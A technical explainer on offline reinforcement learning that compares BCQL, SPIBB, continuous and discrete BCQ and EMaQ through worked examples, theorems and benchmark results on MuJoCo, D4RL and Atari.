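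$$Q(s_0,a_1) = 1 + 0.9\,Q(s_1,a_0), \qquad Q(s_1,a_0) = 0.9\,Q(s_0,a_1)$$

Substituting one into the other gives $Q(s_0,a_1) = 1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.26$ and $Q(s_1,a_0) \approx 4.74$.

Kernel-based reinforcement learning has only one record of each action here, so it gives that action the same value in both states.

| State and action | In the dataset | True optimal value | Kernel method | BCQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
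| $s_0$, $a_1$ | yes | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| $s_0$, $a_0$ | no | 4.74 | 4.74 | excluded |
| $s_1$, $a_0$ | yes | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| $s_1$, $a_1$ | no | 4.26 | 5.26 | excluded |

Only one entry is wrong, and it is too high by 1, the reward that $a_1$ earns in the other state. This error makes $a_1$ look best in every state, so an agent that starts in $s_0$ collects a reward of 1, moves to $s_1$ and stays there forever, for a return of 1 instead of 5.26.

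The kernel method restricts the maximum in its backups to logged pairs, so its values for those pairs are correct. Its error comes from comparing all actions, including unseen ones, when it chooses what to do. If the backups also used the unseen pairs, the estimate for $a_1$ would rise to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the value of earning a reward at every step. BCQL applies the restriction both in its backups and when choosing actions, so it can only choose $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_0$ in $s_1$, which is the optimal policy.

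Q-learning can fail here even with a table, which does not generalise between entries. If every entry starts at 20, unconstrained Q-learning converges to 19 and 18 for the logged pairs and leaves the unseen pairs at 20. The greedy policy then takes an unseen action in both states and never earns any reward. BCQL converges to 5.26 and 4.74 for the logged pairs from any starting values.

With one logged action per state, BCQL can only copy the data. Suppose instead that the behaviour policy chose $a_0$ and $a_1$ equally often in $s_0$, and that the dataset contains both. The behaviour policy's return from $s_0$ is about 3.45. Under BCQL, the value of $a_0$, which wastes a step, is $0.9 \times 5.26 = 4.74$, so BCQL chooses $a_1$ and gets a return of 5.26.

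### How far the promise holds

Theorem 4 compares BCQL only with batch-constrained policies, so it is narrower than Fujimoto and colleagues' conclusion that BCQL is guaranteed to outperform any behaviour policy from any state in the dataset. The behaviour policy need not be batch-constrained. A random policy, for example, can take actions that do not occur in a finite sample.

In an example with a single decision, action A gives a reward of 0, action B gives 1,000, and the behaviour policy chooses B 1% of the time. The chance that B never appears in 50 logged episodes is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. If B is missing, BCQL can only choose A and get 0, which is less than the behaviour policy's expected return of 10, even though the problem is deterministic and the dataset coherent. With 500 episodes, the chance of missing B falls below 1%.

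The theorem guarantees that from any logged state, BCQL's return is at least that of every complete logged trajectory passing through that state. But BCQL beats the policy that generated the data only if the sample includes what made that policy good. Both comparisons depend on deterministic transitions. In a random environment, BCQL would estimate from the two lucky recoveries above that the treatment always works.

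The guarantee can also hold without any improvement. Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested BCQL on a 10-by-10 maze with a dataset of four trajectories. Few squares had more than one recorded move, so BCQL rarely had a choice of moves. It reached the goal from 11 of the 57 squares in the dataset, no better than behaviour cloning.

The alternative from Hepburn and colleagues allows any move that leads to a state in the dataset, even if the dataset doesn't contain that move. It reached the goal from all 57 squares, and they proved that in deterministic problems it never produces a worse policy than BCQL. For full optimality, it needs every state to appear in the data, whereas BCQL needs every state-action pair. But it requires knowing which states are one step apart. This is obvious in a maze, but for a robot it has to come from a learned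 model, which can be wrong.

### Falling back on the behaviour policy

BCQL admits an action after one observation and excludes it otherwise. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a more cautious rule for environments with random transitions. Their algorithm, SPIBB, starts from a known behaviour policy, which they call the baseline. It departs from the baseline only where the dataset has enough evidence. ("Bootstrapping" in the name refers to this reliance on the baseline, not to training on one's own estimates.)

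The algorithm counts how often each state-action pair occurs and compares the count with a threshold $N_{\min}$. For a rare pair, the new policy copies the baseline's probability. It gives all the remaining probability to the highest-valued well-sampled action. A variant treats the baseline's probability for a rare action as a ceiling, so it can drop rare actions that look bad. Laroche and colleagues illustrate the two rules with one state and four actions. The last column adds what BCQL would do if all four actions appeared in the data.

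| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough data? | SPIBB | SPIBB variant | BCQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Action $a_4$ has the highest estimate but little data behind it. BCQL always chooses it, while SPIBB chooses it no more often than the baseline did. SPIBB's limit on $a_4$ also lowers the learning target. With a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.9, the target for a transition into this state is $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ under BCQL and $0.9 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 4) = 2.7$ under SPIBB.

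SPIBB has a guarantee for random environments. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected return falls short of the baseline's by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}} \log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} - \big(\hat{J}(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi_\beta)\big)$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $\hat{J}$ is a policy's return in the model estimated from the data. The proof merges each stretch of copied baseline behaviour into the well-sampled choice before it, so every transition in the resulting problem has enough data. It can then bound the errors in evaluating the new policy and the baseline, and the first term is the sum of these two bounds.

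The bound is very loose. Laroche and colleagues ran SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a discount of 0.95 and a return of at most 1. For $N_{\min} = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound's first term is about 181. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million observations per pair. In practice, users tune the threshold. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also call the amount of data needed for a tight guarantee prohibitive. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) proposes reducing that amount by using known relations between transition probabilities.

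The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On the grid, moves went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and measured the average result and the worst 1% of runs. Unconstrained learning from the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but some runs were catastrophic even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the data held only one or two examples of them, and a lucky example made a bad action look good. The SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. The main version did nearly as well, failing slightly at low thresholds on datasets of ten trajectories. On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce, and unconstrained learning did better. With a very good baseline, only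 the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst runs.

They also tested a neural-network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter with nine thrust settings, replacing exact counts with a measure of how often the same action was taken in similar states. Deep Q-learning without the constraint did much worse than the baseline. The SPIBB version improved average performance at every threshold from 1 upwards, and performance in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) later replaced the hard cut-off with a gradual one, which improved safety and average performance at a threshold of 10.

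SPIBB depends heavily on its baseline. If the behaviour policy is unknown, an algorithm has to estimate it from the same sparse data that made the fallback necessary, as Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*. In one of their small test problems, SPIBB with an estimated baseline became less likely to find the best policy as the dataset grew, because rare transitions began to appear and the algorithm used their unreliable values. It recovered only at very large sample sizes.

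SPIBB limits only how much worse the new policy can be than the old one, so the new policy can be dangerous if the old one was. Galesloot and colleagues therefore first remove actions they cannot show from the data to be safe enough. They assume they know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, compute each action's worst-case chance of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one, and run SPIBB on the remaining actions. On four benchmarks, this mostly improved both average and worst-case results, especially with little data.

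## BCQ for continuous actions

BCQL looks up which actions the dataset contains for each state. This lookup is little use for a simulated robot, whose states and actions are vectors of real numbers. The robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so almost every logged state has only one logged action, which BCQL can only copy. BCQ replaces the lookup with a generative model, a network that proposes actions the behaviour policy could plausibly have taken in a given state. A second network adjusts the proposals slightly, and a pair of critics scores the results.

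Fujimoto and colleagues want the policy to stay close to the data, reach familiar states, and earn a high return. They prioritize closeness to the data because the other two aims can't be estimated without nearby data.

### Imitating the logged actions

An ordinary network trained to predict the logged action does badly when the data contain more than one sensible action. Suppose half the logged drivers steered left around an obstacle (−0.8) and half steered right (+0.8). The prediction with the lowest squared error is 0, which no driver chose and which steers straight into the obstacle.

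BCQ uses a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) instead. It adds a random input, the latent vector $z$, so that the same state can produce different actions. An encoder network takes a logged state and action and outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each component of $z$. Training draws $z$ from that distribution, and a decoder network $D(s,z)$ tries to reconstruct the action. The loss for one logged pair is

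$$\big(D(s,z) - a\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2J}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)$$

where $J$, the number of components of $z$, is twice the number of action dimensions. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution, and it is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1.

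In the driving example, the encoder might map left turns to negative values of $z$ and right turns to positive ones. The KL term keeps these values spread around zero, so a draw from the standard normal should decode to one of the two turns. This lets BCQ generate actions for a state without the driver's action as input.

BCQ draws each component of $z$ from a standard normal distribution and clips it to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, to limit generalisation beyond the actions in the data. Only 38% of draws fall in that range, and clipping moves the rest to the nearer end. Hopper has three torques and therefore six latent components, so about 99.7% of proposals have at least one component at the limit. Clipping also excludes actions that the decoder associates with more distant codes, even if the behaviour policy sometimes took them. *PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020) instead trained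 a policy to choose $z$ directly and let each component range from −2 to 2, which covers 95% of the distribution.

### Candidates and small adjustments

For each state, BCQ decodes ten random draws of $z$ into ten candidate actions. The best action may lie between them, and finding it by sampling alone could take too many draws. A perturbation network $\xi(s,a)$ therefore adjusts each candidate to increase its estimated value. The network's outputs lie between $-\Phi$ and $\Phi$, and *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) gives $\Phi = 0.05$ as the original setting. If torques run from −1 to 1, the network can move a candidate torque of 0.60 to anywhere between 0.55 and 0.65.

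Like DDPG's actor, the perturbation network learns by gradient ascent on the critic's value, but it can make only small changes to the candidate actions proposed by the generative model. In Hopper, the regions it can reach around ten candidates cover at most 0.125% of the action space. An action outside those regions cannot be used in the target, even if the critic overestimates its value.

### The weighted minimum of two critics

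BCQ computes the learning target from the adjusted candidates $a_1, \dots, a_{10}$ at the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{i}\Big[0.75 \min_{j=1,2} Q'_j(s',a_i) + 0.25 \max_{j=1,2} Q'_j(s',a_i)\Big]$$

Here $Q'_1$ and $Q'_2$ are the slowly updated target copies of the critics. The expression in brackets equals the average of their two values minus a quarter of the gap between them, so it penalizes disagreement. A weight of 1 instead of 0.75 on the minimum would give the minimum itself, as in TD3, and a weight of 0.5 would give the average.

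Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.99, and the next state has three candidates.

| Candidate | First critic | Second critic | Average | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| B | 14 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The highest weighted score is 9, so the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 9 = 9.91$. With the first critic alone, candidate B would have the highest score and the target would be $1 + 0.99 \times 14 = 14.86$. The three averages are identical, so the choice depends on how much the critics differ.

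Fujimoto and colleagues treat disagreement between the two critics as a sign of uncertainty. In their view, the penalty pushes the policy away from actions that lead to rare or unseen states, which is BCQ's second aim. Like TD3's minimum, the penalty fails when both critics overestimate an action's value, so BCQ depends on the generative model to avoid proposing unfamiliar actions.

### One training step

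Training repeats the following step:

1. Draw 100 transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from the dataset.
2. Update the VAE on the 100 logged state-action pairs.
3. Decode ten candidates at each next state $s'$ and shift them with the target copy of the perturbation network, which makes 1,000 candidates in all.
4. Compute the target $y$ for each transition. If the episode really ended at $s'$, the target is just $r$. Hitting a time limit does not count as an ending.
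5. Move both critics towards the same $y$ by reducing their squared errors.
6. Decode one action at each logged state $s$, and update the perturbation network so that its shift raises the first critic's value.
7. Move the target copies of the critics and the perturbation network 0.5% of the way towards the current versions.

The VAE has two hidden layers of 750 units, and the other networks have layers of 400 and 300. All of them use a learning rate of 0.001.

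To act in a new state, the trained policy decodes ten candidates, shifts them and takes the one with the highest value under the first critic, without using the weighted minimum. With the values in the table above, it would choose candidate B, even though the target uses a different candidate. The policy is also random because it decodes new candidates each time it visits a state.

Software libraries have changed some of these details. Tianshou samples ten candidates for the target but 100 when the policy acts, according to its *bcq* reference page. DI-engine also uses 100 at evaluation. The policy therefore picks the best of 100 candidates using critics that have estimated the value of picking the best of ten.

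### Between cloning and Q-learning

The number of candidates $n$ and the perturbation range $\Phi$ control how far BCQ can depart from the data. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, BCQ takes the one action its generative model samples, which is behaviour cloning. With unlimited candidates and a perturbation range as wide as the action space, it can choose any action, which is Q-learning with its usual extrapolation error.

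Sampling alone already gives a large range of behaviour. If the model produces some action with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once among $n$ candidates is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a continuous action, $p$ is the probability of a small region around it.

| Probability under the behaviour policy | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
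| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If the critics give this action the highest value, the policy takes it whenever it is among the candidates, so the table also gives the learned policy's probability of taking it. In the first section's example, the logged drivers braked 90% of the time, steered 10% of the time and never accelerated, and steering was best. Ignoring clipping and perturbation, BCQ would never accelerate either. With ten candidates it would steer 65% of the time and brake 35%, and with 100 it would almost always steer.

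### Density or support

A support constraint would let the policy steer every time, even if the drivers rarely did. BCQ allows this only in the limit of infinitely many candidates. With $n$ candidates, an action's probability can be at most $n$ times its probability under the generative model. At BCQ's original setting of ten candidates, an action that the drivers took 1% of the time can be chosen at most 10% of the time, so BCQ is a loose density constraint.

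The looseness has an exact measure. Rank the model's actions by the critic's value and let $u$ be the fraction of them that rank below a given action. A single random candidate has $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the KL divergence of the policy from the model:

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is at most 1.40 for ten candidates and 3.62 for 100, since ties between actions can only lower it. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) relies on the same property. It learns values for short sequences of actions instead of single ones, and treats picking the best of several samples from a cloned policy as an implicit KL constraint.

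Kumar and colleagues argued that BCQ implicitly keeps the learned distribution close to the behaviour policy, much as cloning does, and that this is too restrictive. In their example, a nearly uniform behaviour policy would force the learned policy to act randomly. That is true if BCQ samples one candidate action, but not if it samples ten. If the critic ranks the candidates correctly, the best of ten uniform samples is better, on average, than 10 out of every 11 available actions. The objection still partly holds in high dimensions, where an action better than 91% of the alternatives may be far from the best one. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that the behaviour policy's distribution restricts BCQ's choices.

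BCQ restricts actions to the support only approximately, because clipping $z$ excludes some actions inside the support and the perturbation network can move a candidate slightly outside it. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classes BCQ as a direct policy constraint but notes that it does not fit the usual formula with a divergence between two policies, since it has no explicit measure of distance to optimise. The original derivation is closer to a density constraint, because Fujimoto and colleagues started from choosing the most likely logged action in each state and introduced the generative model to approximate this.

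### The original experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using four kinds of data. Three were the final-buffer, concurrent and imitation datasets on which DDPG had failed. The fourth, called imperfect demonstrations, had 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise with a scale of 0.3 to its other actions.

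The comparison methods were DDPG, behaviour cloning, cloning with BCQ's VAE, and a version of deep Q-learning that divides each action dimension into ten levels. BCQ matched or exceeded the average return of the logged episodes on all four kinds of data, using the same hyperparameters for each. It also beat every other method except on the imitation data, where ordinary cloning did best. Its value estimates stayed stable, unlike those of DDPG and deep Q-learning.

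The average logged return is easy to match in some of these tests. The final buffer was collected with heavy exploration noise and includes the collecting agent's earliest and worst episodes, while BCQ was evaluated without added noise. Matching the expert in the imitation test is harder, but behavioral cloning could also do it.

The imperfect demonstrations are better evidence that BCQ does more than imitate. Random torques average out to about zero, so a network trained to predict the average action would turn an expert torque of 0.8 into roughly $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. Cloning, DDPG and deep Q-learning all did poorly on this data, while BCQ strongly outperformed the noisy demonstrator. If BCQ's model reproduced the mixture accurately, about seven of every ten candidates would be noisy versions of the expert's action, and the critics would have been trained on enough random actions to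 rate them lower.

#### Changing the perturbation range

On the imitation data, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable as $\Phi$ increased, which is expected from extrapolation error on such narrow data. The test doesn't measure how much a wider range would help on varied data, where there is more to gain from moving away from the generated actions. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded only that $\Phi$ should be small enough to keep actions near the generated ones and large enough to allow learning when the dataset includes exploratory actions.

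#### Replacing the generative model with an ensemble

A more obvious way to avoid unfamiliar actions is to train several critics and choose actions on which they agree. Fujimoto and colleagues tried this on the Hopper imitation data with ensembles of four and ten Q-networks. They trained a policy to pick the action whose value estimates had the smallest standard deviation across the ensemble, regardless of how high those estimates were. With a perfect measure of uncertainty, this policy would have copied the expert.

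The value estimates were stable, and more critics gave a better estimate of uncertainty, but neither ensemble kept the policy to the expert's actions, and both performed worse than BCQ. Even ten critics could not reliably identify the familiar actions, which suggests that BCQ's generative model contributes more to the constraint than its pair of critics does.

#### Random data in small problems

BCQ also learned the pendulum and two-jointed-arm tasks from the random data on which DDPG had succeeded. Its value estimates were steadier than DDPG's on the pendulum, and it performed better on the arm task. Cloning could not have solved either task from this data. With only 5,000 samples, the VAE needed an extra penalty on large weights.

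#### Instability on HalfCheetah

BCQ never failed at the reported settings, but with slightly different hyperparameters it occasionally failed on HalfCheetah's concurrent data. In these failures, the value function became unstable after 750,000 or more training steps on some seeds. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the VAE had stopped producing actions like those in the data, and that more training or a better VAE would help, but they did not test this explanation. The policy still performed well in these runs. They credited this to the parts of BCQ that resemble cloning.

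This makes the single set of hyperparameters look less robust than the main results suggest. Wu and colleagues later tuned $\Phi$ separately for each robot, and BCQ still performed clearly worse than methods that explicitly penalise divergence from the behaviour policy.

### EMaQ

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, asked whether BCQ needs its perturbation network. They reasoned that with a good enough generative model and enough candidates, some candidate will already be close to the best supported action. Their algorithm, expected-max Q-learning (EMaQ), keeps only the generative model and the critics. It samples $N$ actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value, both when computing the target and when acting.

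#### The sampled maximum as a backup

Write $\mu$ for the generative model's estimate of the behaviour policy. The EMaQ backup is

$$\mathcal{T}^N_\mu Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_N \sim \mu(\cdot|s')}\Big[\max_i Q(s',a_i)\Big]$$

In a finite problem, repeated EMaQ backups converge to a unique function $Q^N_\mu$ for any $N$, for the same reason that ordinary Bellman backups converge. This function is the true Q-function of the policy that samples $N$ actions from $\mu$ and takes the one with the highest $Q^N_\mu$. The analysis describes the policy that the algorithm runs, whereas the BCQL theorems assume a maximum over every logged action.

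With $N = 1$, the backup evaluates $\mu$. Increasing $N$ never lowers the value, because adding a candidate cannot lower a maximum. As $N$ grows, the value approaches that of the best policy within the support of $\mu$, as long as $\mu$ gives the optimal actions probability at least $p > 0$ in every state.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also bounded the loss from stopping at a finite $N$. Let $\Delta(s,N)$ be the expected gap in state $s$ between the best supported action and the best of $N$ samples, as measured by the optimal supported Q-function $Q^*_\mu$. Then

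$$\max_{s,a}\big|Q^N_\mu - Q^*_\mu\big| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_s \Delta(s,N), \qquad \Delta(s,N) \le (1-p)^N \times (\text{highest return} - \text{lowest return})$$

The factor $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that none of the samples is optimal.

For example, in a task with one state, one action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, and the behaviour policy takes the good action 1% of the time. With a discount of 0.99, the best possible return is 100. The policy's return is 100 times the chance that the good action appears among the candidates, so it is 1 with one candidate, 9.6 with ten and 63 with 100. About 460 candidates are enough to come within 1 of the best return. The bound would require 916, and with ten candidates it allows a loss of almost 9,000, even though no return can exceed 100.

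The bound is loose because it assumes that every miss, at every step, is as harmful as possible. In many tasks the second-best candidate is nearly as good as the best, and $\Delta(s,N)$ falls quickly as $N$ grows. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest using how quickly it falls to measure the difficulty of an offline problem.

#### What happened with more samples

The experiments tested seven values of $N$ from 5 to 400 on D4RL's HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d datasets. In almost every setting, five candidates were enough to improve significantly on the cloned policy. On HalfCheetah's random data, taking the best of five uniformly random actions at each step raised the return from about 0 to 2,000, a normalised score of about 18. That is far from expert performance, but it shows that BCQ-style sampling from a random behaviour policy can produce better-than-random behaviour.

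More candidates improved the policy in several settings, as the theory predicts. But on the medium-expert data, performance tended to fall as $N$ grew, and in some other settings it was erratic. The theory assumes exact values, while a learned critic can overrate an odd action that the model generates by mistake. An action that the model generates once in a thousand draws appears among ten candidates 1% of the time and among 400 candidates 33% of the time. A small $N$ limits the damage from errors in both the model and the critic.

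Some of the decline had more ordinary causes. On HalfCheetah, large values of $N$ slowed learning so much that the runs ended before converging. On Hopper, increasing the batch size from 100 to 256 transitions largely fixed the problem.

#### The choice of generative model

EMaQ's autoregressive model divides each action dimension into 40 intervals and picks an interval for one dimension at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. When Ghasemipour and colleagues substituted a VAE like BCQ's, with the same clipping of $z$, EMaQ did much worse. In most cases it scored below the published results for BEAR, and its performance no longer rose steadily with $N$.

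The two models were almost equally good as cloned policies, so this difference did not show up in their returns. Cloning depends mostly on the common actions, but the maximum over many samples can come from a single rare, bad action with an inflated value. Ghasemipour and colleagues point to a known weakness of VAEs: the codes the encoder produces do not match the standard normal distribution from which the model later draws. Clipping the drawn codes is a common patch. Their finding gives some support to Fujimoto and colleagues' suspicion about the VAE on HalfCheetah. Many newer methods of this kind have replaced the VAE with more recent generative models.

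#### EMaQ against BCQ

To compare the two algorithms directly, Ghasemipour and colleagues gave both the same autoregressive model, which they trained beforehand and then froze. The table shows normalised scores on some harder D4RL tasks. In the kitchen tasks a robot arm has to complete several chores, in the maze tasks a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, and in the pen task a robot hand turns a pen.

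| Task | Cloning | BCQ | EMaQ | Best $N$ for EMaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, complete | 27.2 | 26.5 | 36.9 | 64 |
| Kitchen, partial | 46.2 | 69.3 | 74.6 | 8 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 52.5 | 65.5 | 70.8 | 8 |
| Small maze | 59.0 | 25.5 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Small maze, diverse | 58.8 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 50 |
| Pen, cloned data | 24.5 | 43.8 | 27.9 | 128 |

In the small mazes, BCQ at first performed nearly as well as EMaQ but deteriorated sharply with further training, while EMaQ remained stable after twice as many steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that the perturbation network may be responsible, because even a bounded shift can move a candidate action to where the critic is wrong. The ablation on expert data supports this explanation. However, BCQ clearly outperformed EMaQ on the pen task, so removing the network is not always an improvement.

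These scores are for the best hyperparameter setting on each task, found by running the policies in the simulator. The version of BCQ tested differed from the original in that it had 16 critics, took their plain minimum and used the new generative model. On the medium and large mazes, cloning, BCQ, BEAR and EMaQ all scored close to zero. EMaQ was also slower to train, because its autoregressive model generates each action one dimension at a time and the algorithm needs many actions for every target.

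## BCQ for discrete actions

Continuous BCQ samples candidate actions because it cannot list every possible action. An Atari game has at most 18 joystick actions, so a network can output a probability for each one. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues used these probabilities to build a much simpler BCQ, with no variational autoencoder, perturbation network or weighted pair of critics.

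### The probability filter

BCQ compares the probability that a cloning network $G(a|s)$ gives each action with that of the most likely action, and keeps only the actions for which

$$\frac{G(a|s)}{\max_{\hat{a}} G(\hat{a}|s)} > \tau$$

The policy takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. Fujimoto and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.3.

The learning target uses the same filter with Double DQN, so the current Q-network picks the next action and the older target network supplies its value. This example uses a state with four actions and invented Q-values.

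| Action | Cloned probability | Ratio to the most likely | Kept at 0.3 | Current network | Target network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | yes | 5 | 5.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.42 | yes | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.23 | no | 8 | 7 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.02 | no | 20 | 18 |

BCQ chooses between A and B. The current network gives B the higher value, so with a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99 the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 6 = 6.94$. Without the filter, Double DQN would pick D and the target would be $1 + 0.99 \times 18 = 18.82$. The second network does not prevent this error because it overestimates D too.

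With a threshold of 0, every action passes, since the cloning network never outputs a probability of exactly zero, and the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning with Double DQN targets. As the threshold approaches 1, only the most likely action passes, and the algorithm imitates the data. At exactly 1, the strict inequality would reject every action. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) uses "at least" instead, so the most likely action still passes. In that paper's preliminary Atari runs, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 performed similarly and 0.05 did much worse.

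Because the threshold is relative, it adapts to the state. If 18 actions are equally likely, each has a probability of 5.6%, so an absolute cutoff of 0.3 would reject them all, while the relative one keeps them all. But the filter can be very strict when the behaviour policy strongly favours one action. In the earlier example, the logged drivers braked 90% of the time and steered 10%. Steering has a ratio of 0.11, so BCQ rejects it at a threshold of 0.3, even if the log contains thousands of examples of steering, because the filter depends on how common an action is relative to the most common one, not on the amount of data.

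BCQ can put all its probability on any action it keeps, whatever probability the cloned policy gives that action. Discrete BCQ is therefore closer to a support constraint than continuous BCQ is, though it sets a rather high bar for counting an action as supported.

### The Atari benchmark

Fujimoto and colleagues wanted data like that collected by a deployed system, which usually runs one policy for a fixed period. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN) online for 10 million steps on each of nine Atari games, then froze it and used it to collect 10 million new transitions. The agent acted at random 20% of the time in 80% of episodes, and only 0.1% of the time in the rest, so the dataset contained both exploratory play and the agent's best play.

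They compared five algorithms offline:

- DQN, in its standard form.
- QR-DQN, which predicts a range of quantiles of the return as well as its average.
- Random ensemble mixture (REM), which trains randomly weighted averages of many Q-estimates.
- KL-Control, which penalises departures from a cloned policy.
- Discrete BCQ.

The researchers left out BEAR, partly because it relies on continuous actions. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with three random seeds and scored it over ten episodes every 50,000 steps.

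BCQ did best in all nine games. DQN, QR-DQN and REM did poorly. QR-DQN, the best of the three, generally scored below even the noisy policy that had collected the data. KL-Control often started well and then failed as its value estimates diverged downwards. It performed well in Enduro and Seaquest, where its estimates stayed stable.

However, BCQ only matched the DQN agent playing without its added noise on most games. Fujimoto and colleagues described this result as closer to robust imitation than to true batch reinforcement learning.

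The noise scheme largely explains this result. With 18 actions and 20% random play, the agent takes its preferred action about 81% of the time and each of the others about 1.1% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.014, far below the threshold of 0.3, and even with three actions it would be 0.077. An accurate cloning network would therefore leave BCQ only the DQN agent's preferred action in every state. BCQ can choose between actions only where the network gives more than one of them substantial probability. The benchmark shows that the filter prevents the collapse of ordinary Q-learning, but it gives little evidence that BCQ can improve on a competent policy.

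### Learning from an agent's whole history

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about ordinary algorithms. They trained DQN agents online on 60 Atari games and saved all 50 million transitions from each agent. They trained other agents offline on this data, with no constraint on the policy. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of the fully trained online DQN.

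| Offline algorithm | Median score | Games (of 60) where it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

Switching the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, accounted for most of DQN's improvement.

The history was five times as large as the other benchmark's dataset, but size alone cannot explain the disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues trained QR-DQN and REM on a random 10% of the trajectories, about 5 million transitions, and both still performed about as well as online DQN on most of the five games tested. They also trained both algorithms on only the first 20 million frames of the history, again about 5 million transitions, which came from an agent that was still playing badly. Both algorithms beat the best policy in that data on most games. The same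 algorithms failed on Fujimoto and colleagues' dataset, which had twice as many transitions as either of these subsets.

The more important difference is that a full training history is more diverse. It contains the choices of thousands of successive versions of an agent, from nearly random play to expert play. If the learner overrates an action, some earlier version has probably tried it in a similar state, and the recorded outcome corrects the estimate. A single frozen agent repeats its preferred action and tries each alternative only occasionally. Diversity hurts cloning, which did poorly on the full histories because it copied the bad play along with the good.

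Diverse data does not help if there is too little of it. With 1% of the history, QR-DQN and REM performed far worse. The 2021 paper on the software library *d3rlpy* tested discrete BCQ at this size, 500,000 transitions per game, with ten seeds. The table gives average raw game scores, including those of conservative Q-learning (CQL), a later method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data.

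| Game | QR-DQN | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −16.6 | 13.8 | 16.3 |
| Breakout | 9.0 | 40.7 | 89.8 |
| Qbert | 696 | 8,059 | 15,792 |
| Seaquest | 603 | 1,005 | 821 |
| Asterix | 551 | 857 | 1,637 |

BCQ beat QR-DQN on all five games, though CQL beat BCQ on four of them.

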